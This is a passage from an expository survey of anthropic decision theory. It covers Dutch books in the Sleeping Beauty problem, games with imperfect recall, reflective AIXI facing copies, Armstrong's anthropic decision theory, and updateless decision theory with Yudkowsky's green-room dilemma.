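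Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains why this works only on some halfers. An evidential halfer takes her acceptance as evidence that, if the coin landed tails, she also accepts on the other day. She therefore expects to gain 10 on heads and lose 20 on tails, so she refuses. A thirder, who gives heads a probability of 1/3, also refuses. But a thirder who reasons evidentially counts the second awakening twice, once in her probability and once in her stakes. A bookmaker can exploit this by selling her an even bet of 25 on heads on Sunday, then offering her a bet at each awakening that loses 30 on heads and gains 10 on tails. She accepts them all and loses 5 however the coin lands.

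| Beauty's credence and decision rule | Expected gain from Hitchcock's waking bet | Expected gain from the bet that loses 30 or gains 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder, causal | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Halfer, evidential | −5 | −5 |
| Halfer, causal | 0 | −10 |
| Thirder, evidential | −10 | +3.3 |
| Value of always accepting, judged on Sunday | −5 | −5 |

A Beauty who is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer always agrees with the judgment she made on Sunday about whether a bet is worth taking. The causal thirder gives more probability to the world with two awakenings, and the evidential halfer counts that world's payoff twice, so the extra awakening affects both calculations in the same way. Rachael Briggs (2010) proved that neither is vulnerable to a Dutch book in Sleeping Beauty or a range of variants. The bets therefore can't show which credence is right unless we already know which decision theory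 is right.

Some halfers remain vulnerable to a sure loss. On David Lewis's view, Beauty gives heads a probability of 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, so she will then accept a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 15 on tails. If she also made an even bet of 12.5 on tails on Sunday, she loses 2.5 however the coin lands. Evidential reasoning doesn't protect her, because the Monday bet is offered only once. Double-halfers avoid this loss because they still give heads 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, so they reject the Monday bet.

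Both sides have since tried to break the tie. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for this problem. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) objects to the assumption that Beauty should maximize the expected value of her bets. A gambler who wants her wealth to grow in the long run should instead maximize its expected logarithm. If Beauty can bet on tails at even odds each time she wakes, the best plan she can make on Sunday is to stake a third of her wealth each time. A thirder, who gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes, calculates the same stake, while a halfer who treats each bet separately stakes nothing. Abramowitz concludes that a thirder who bets this way is safe from Dutch books over time but a halfer isn't.

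### Rooms of different colors

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Conitzer drops this assumption in a variant where Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets the Monday awakening. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color of Monday's. If she wakes in a white room, she can rule out black on Monday and grey on Tuesday. The other three cases are equally likely, so she assigns probability 2/3 to the two rooms being opposite colors. Halfers and thirders should agree on this, because she wakes twice in every case.

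Before the experiment, Beauty accepts a bet that gains 22 if the second coin comes up grey and loses 20 if it comes up opposite. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, the bookmaker offers her a bet that loses 24 on grey and gains 9 on opposite. If she always accepts, she loses 2 overall whichever way the coin lands. A Beauty who follows causal decision theory refuses the second bet, because she expects (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2. A Beauty who follows evidential decision theory reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one, so she counts the gain of 9 twice on opposite. She expects (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = +4 and accepts.

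She mistakenly counts only the black rooms where accepting makes money, because seeing that her own room is white has ruled out the case where accepting in a black room loses money. Before the experiment, always accepting the second bet is worth −3. The argument works only if she treats her choice in one room as evidence about a choice in a room with different information. An evidential agent who makes such inferences only between awakenings with exactly the same information would refuse.

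### Which pairings allow the best plan

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended the search from bets to games in which an agent forgets. They showed that if a plan is best beforehand, an agent who reconsiders it during the game has no reason to change it under either of two pairings of a belief rule with a decision rule. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) call the belief rules "generalized thirding", which goes with causal decision theory, and "generalized double halving", which goes with evidential decision theory. These correspond to Halpern's multiplying and dividing rules, and the pairings appear in the first and last rows of the driver's table. In this result, a choice is evidence only about what the agent does at moments when it has the same information, so Conitzer's colored rooms aren't a counterexample.

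The converse doesn't hold, because an agent can also have no reason to abandon a bad plan. Suppose Beauty wakes twice for certain and presses a green or a yellow button each time. She gets 10 if she presses green both times, 1 if she presses yellow both times and nothing otherwise. A causal thirder who expects to press yellow on the other day should press yellow today too. An evidential agent presses green, but she can get stuck in the same way if she wakes in rooms of different colors. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer warns that some odd choices in these games come from such failures to coordinate, not from wrong credences. He finds that if the total payoff is the sum of what each awakening contributes, a causal thirder gets the highest expected total, while a halfer sometimes doesn't.

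Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that every finite game with imperfect recall has at least one set of choices that the agent would have no reason to change at any single moment, given its choices at the others. The proof doesn't guarantee that every such set is good, so a designer who relies on it still has to check that the agent settles on a good one.

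Self-locating beliefs can also bring causal decision theory closer to the best plan in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the second box behind. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the boxes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider the possibility that you are a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. Your choice would then determine whether the predictor puts the million in the box. If you care about the real person's winnings, a probability of just over 0.1 percent that you are the simulation is enough for causal decision theory to recommend leaving the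 thousand behind. They also ask how far this approach extends to other problems. The approach requires beliefs about simulations that the agent's ordinary evidence may not support.

### Reflective AIXI and its copies

AIXI chooses causally, because its formula ranks actions by the rewards that follow from them. According to one argument, the version with a reflective oracle would accept Hitchcock's bets and be sure to lose money. The argument assumes the bit counts that match David Lewis's probabilities, and an environment that models amnesia with a second agent whose rewards also go to the first.

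Let $p$ be the probability that the agent accepts the waking bet and $q$ the probability that its copy does. If the bookmaker adds a small bonus $\epsilon$ each time one of them accepts, the expected total from the waking bets is

$$\epsilon\, p - \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - \epsilon)\, q$$

Accepting raises the agent's total by $\epsilon$ whatever the copy does, so the agent accepts. The copy accepts for the same reason, which leaves the pair almost 5 worse off. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

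The agent might foresee this on Sunday. If the bookmaker offers the waking bets only to someone who took Sunday's bet, the agent can avoid the loss by refusing Sunday's bet. If he offers them anyway, the agent takes it as given that it will accept them later. Sunday's bet then still looks slightly profitable because of its own small bonus, so the agent takes it and is certain to lose overall. Under a different assumption about bits, that the shortest programs find awakenings by date, the agent gives heads a probability of 1/3 and refuses the waking bets.

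Bostrom's story of Adam and Eve leads to a different difficulty. The couple know that if they embrace and Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants who live in misery. A serpent uses the Doomsday argument to assure them that Eve almost certainly won't conceive. Suppose embracing is worth 1 to Eve, causing the misery is worth −10, and she is equally likely to be fertile or not. A reflective AIXI in her position that knows it is Eve ignores the serpent. It needs the same number of bits to locate Eve whether or not she later has descendants, so it still expects 1 − 5 = −4 from embracing.

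The result changes if every descendant begins with the same data as Eve and faces the same choice. For a descendant, the misery comes whatever it chooses, and embracing adds 1. If the agent's probability of being Eve is $e$, it gains $1 - 5e$ by embracing, so it should embrace if $e$ is below 20 percent. But $e$ depends on the choice. Suppose Eve embraces and the descendants then have 100 times the weight of a fertile Eve. A barren Eve has the same weight as a fertile one, so $e$ is 2/102, or about 2 percent, and embracing is right. If Eve abstains, a program that produces descendants has to include an exception that overrides her decision. If the exception takes 10 bits, the descendants' weight falls to about a tenth of a fertile Eve's. Then $e$ is about 95 percent, and abstaining is right.

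"I am probably a copy, so I may as well embrace" and "I am probably the original, so I must not" are therefore both self-confirming. The agent's decision rule doesn't choose between them, so the choice depends on how the reflective oracle answers, even though abstaining spares billions of people. AIXI considers what its action causes but ignores how its choice affects the length of the programs that describe its situation.

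### Dropping self-locating probabilities

Dutch books do not separate the two credences, and Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, takes this as a sign that probability is the wrong tool here. His anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, the agent's values and the fact that identical copies decide alike. In his example, Beauty can buy a coupon at each awakening that pays one pound if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks what price $x$ she should be willing to pay.

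If she values the total winnings of all her awakenings, a policy of buying is worth

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2(1-x) + \tfrac12(-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x$$

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she values the average, the two purchases after tails count as one. The policy is then worth $\tfrac12(1-x) - \tfrac12 x = \tfrac12 - x$, and she should pay up to 1/2. The first Beauty behaves like a thirder and the second like a halfer, but neither needs a probability that today is Monday.

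The reference class has a counterpart in this theory. Suppose Beauty averages over everyone she cares about, including $m$ people outside the experiment. Her highest price becomes

$$x = \frac{2(1+m)}{4+3m}$$

The most she will pay is 0.50 if the group she cares about includes nobody else, about 0.64 if it includes eight others, and approaches 2/3 as the number of others grows. Enlarging this group changes what she will pay, much as enlarging the reference class under the self-sampling assumption changes an agent's beliefs about the coin.

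Selfish copies are harder to analyze. In the incubator version, suppose heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, who are identical apart from their names, and tails creates both. A Beauty who identifies with her own body doesn't care about the heads world in which only Snow White exists. Buying at price $x$ is worth $\tfrac14(-x) + \tfrac12(1-x)$ to her, so she should pay up to 2/3. A Beauty who identifies with her psychology cares about whoever exists after heads, so she should pay up to 1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is less clearly defined than altruism.

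Armstrong justifies these prices with three principles. An agent can commit its later selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share its preferences. The history behind a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices and outcomes are the same. Agents should make the same choice in two problems that have the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs. A causal decision theorist would dispute the third principle, which is needed only for the selfish cases, because it rules out in advance the case in which only one copy buys.

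For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong introduces "self-confirming linkings". A linking is a restriction on two agents' joint decisions, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads them to make it true. Suppose each copy wants to maximize the total and has an independent 50 percent chance of liking the coupon's color, which adds 5 pence to the coupon's value. If the price is below 2/3 of a pound or more than 5 pence above that, the copies can safely believe that they will decide alike. Between those prices they can't, because a copy that likes the color might be tempted to buy alone. Armstrong leaves open how different agents should divide the gains from cooperating.

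### The updateless dilemma

Armstrong describes his theory as a special case of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed. An ordinary agent updates its probabilities on what it observes and then picks the best action. An updateless agent picks a complete policy $\pi$, which specifies an action for each possible observation, and scores it with the probabilities it had at the start:

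$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_w P(w)\, U(w, \pi)$$

Here $U(w,\pi)$ is how good world $w$ is if the agent follows $\pi$ wherever it acts in that world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised a case in which the two methods disagree. A machine makes 20 copies of you. If a fair coin lands heads, 18 of them wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones. If it lands tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red ones. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to accept a deal. If they all say yes, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. You care about all your copies equally.

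Before the experiment, the policy of saying yes is worth

$$\tfrac12(18 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 3) + \tfrac12(2 \cdot 1 - 18 \cdot 3) = \tfrac12(12) + \tfrac12(-52) = -20$$

so you want your copies to refuse. You then wake in a green room. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions both give heads 90 percent, since 18 of 20 copies see green after heads and 2 of 20 after tails. If you assume that the others will answer as you do, saying yes is now worth

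$$0.9 \cdot 12 + 0.1 \cdot (-52) = +5.6$$

and you accept. You could predict this change of mind and would pay beforehand to prevent it.

The numbers are the same without copying if 20 different people draw marbles from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and everyone who draws green has to vote on the same deal. Someone who draws a green marble should surely be 90 percent confident that the bucket is mostly green. That confidence also gives the right answer to a private bet. If each person with a green marble separately took a bet that wins 1 if the bucket is mostly green and loses 3 if it is mostly red, the group's expected total gain would be $\tfrac12 \cdot 18 - \tfrac12 \cdot 6 = 6$.

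The error is to credit each voter with the whole result. After heads, 18 copies decide jointly and each counts the full gain of 12, while after tails only 2 copies count the full loss of 52. Bostrom suggested dividing the responsibility among the voters. Each copy would then value a yes at 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −2 and refuse. Generalized double halving also corrects the error. It keeps the credence in heads at 1/2, because both worlds contain a copy that sees green, and an evidential agent with that credence again values a yes at −20.

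Whether a causal agent with 90 percent confidence in heads accepts depends on what the other copies do. If they are going to refuse, its vote makes no difference, so it has no reason to depart from the best plan, which is to refuse. But if they are going to accept, its vote decides the outcome, and it expects to gain 5.6 by accepting too. All 20 copies could therefore end up following a plan that loses 20 on average.

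An agent that uses UDT compares only −20 with 0 and refuses. It makes the same comparison after it sees the green walls, so its preference can't reverse. It also gets the driver's 4/3 and rejects Hitchcock's waking bet at −5 and Conitzer's at −3. An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, because its policy can be a branching plan like the one for the robot in the corridor.

However, an updateless agent also has to give weight to outcomes that it knows didn't happen. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for 100 dollars if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. The policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars before the toss, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing the coin land tails. Its choices also depend permanently on its starting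 probabilities, so bad ones can keep influencing it after the evidence has shown they were wrong.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects choosing credences by how well they fit a decision theory. On this view, a rule such as the self-indication assumption needs its own epistemic justification, and problems that arise from combining it with evidential decision theory don't refute it. One can accept this and still conclude that an agent shouldn't apply its updated credences to a joint decision in the usual way.

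### What an updateless agent still needs to know

An agent that uses UDT still faces a problem of self-location. The UDT formula contains no probability that the agent is one copy or another, but to calculate $U(w,\pi)$, the agent must know which events in $w$ depend on its policy. Suppose researchers install a small software update between Beauty's two awakenings. If the agent assumes that its policy covers only the Monday program, it will value Hitchcock's waking bet at 0 plus the bonus and accept. If the updated program reasons in the same way, it also accepts, and the agent has a sure loss. To use the formula, an updateless agent needs a test, such as the bridge transform, for whether a physical process runs its program. It also needs a view about whether its policy covers programs that are merely similar.

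The agent must also decide how to count copies. If its values give the tails world $k$ times as much weight as the heads world, it should pay up to $k/(1+k)$ for Armstrong's coupon. Suppose heads leaves one copy on a thin computer, and tails leaves one on a computer twice as thick. The highest price is 1/2 if the thick computer runs one mind and 2/3 if it runs two. UDT treats this as a question about the agent's values, and Dai has said that the theory generally turns anthropic problems into ethical ones. A designer who doesn't know how many minds the thick computer runs still has to choose a value of $k$ for the agent.

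An updateless agent doesn't have to work out whether it is a Boltzmann brain, because its policy applies both to the ordinary observer and to any Boltzmann brain with the same data. Since a brain that is about to dissolve can achieve almost nothing, the agent can choose the policy that is best for the ordinary observer. But if the agent cares mainly about how its own next moment will feel, rather than about what it can achieve, the number of Boltzmann brains matters again.

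Self-interest is the hardest case to handle. In Yudkowsky's example, a copy in a green room that cares only about its own money gains 1 dollar by accepting, however the coin landed. Beforehand, a selfish person who might become any of the 20 copies expects to lose 1 dollar by accepting. That figure assumes a one-in-twenty chance of becoming each copy, a kind of probability UDT was meant to avoid. If the copies had no common ancestor, there is no earlier person whose plan they could follow.

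*Outlawing anthropics* recommends restating the problem without "I" or "me". Each copy gets a numbered tattoo, and its values refer to an agent by number. This makes the disagreement explicit, since copy 7 wants money for copy 7 and copy 12 wants it for copy 12. But a selfish copy that can't see its tattoo doesn't know which number its values refer to, so its uncertainty about which copy it is has become uncertainty about what it wants.

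A reader's reply to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that a selfish agent who expects its later selves to act against its present preferences should, if it can, make itself updateless and remove the values that refer to "me". Most agents might then descend from ones that had done so. This prediction about which values will spread does not give a selfish copy already in a green room a selfish reason to refuse the dollar.

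Critics also object that people want to know what will happen to them as well as what to do. Suppose an experimenter starts with one person and, every day for a year, copies each person so that there are three, then puts one in a green room and two in red rooms. At the end, everyone remembers a sequence of colors, and for most of them about a third of the rooms were green. Before the first copying, the subject may ask whether to expect such a sequence. He can use UDT to choose bets if he specifies how much he cares about each of the people at the end, but UDT doesn't give him a probability for what he will remember.
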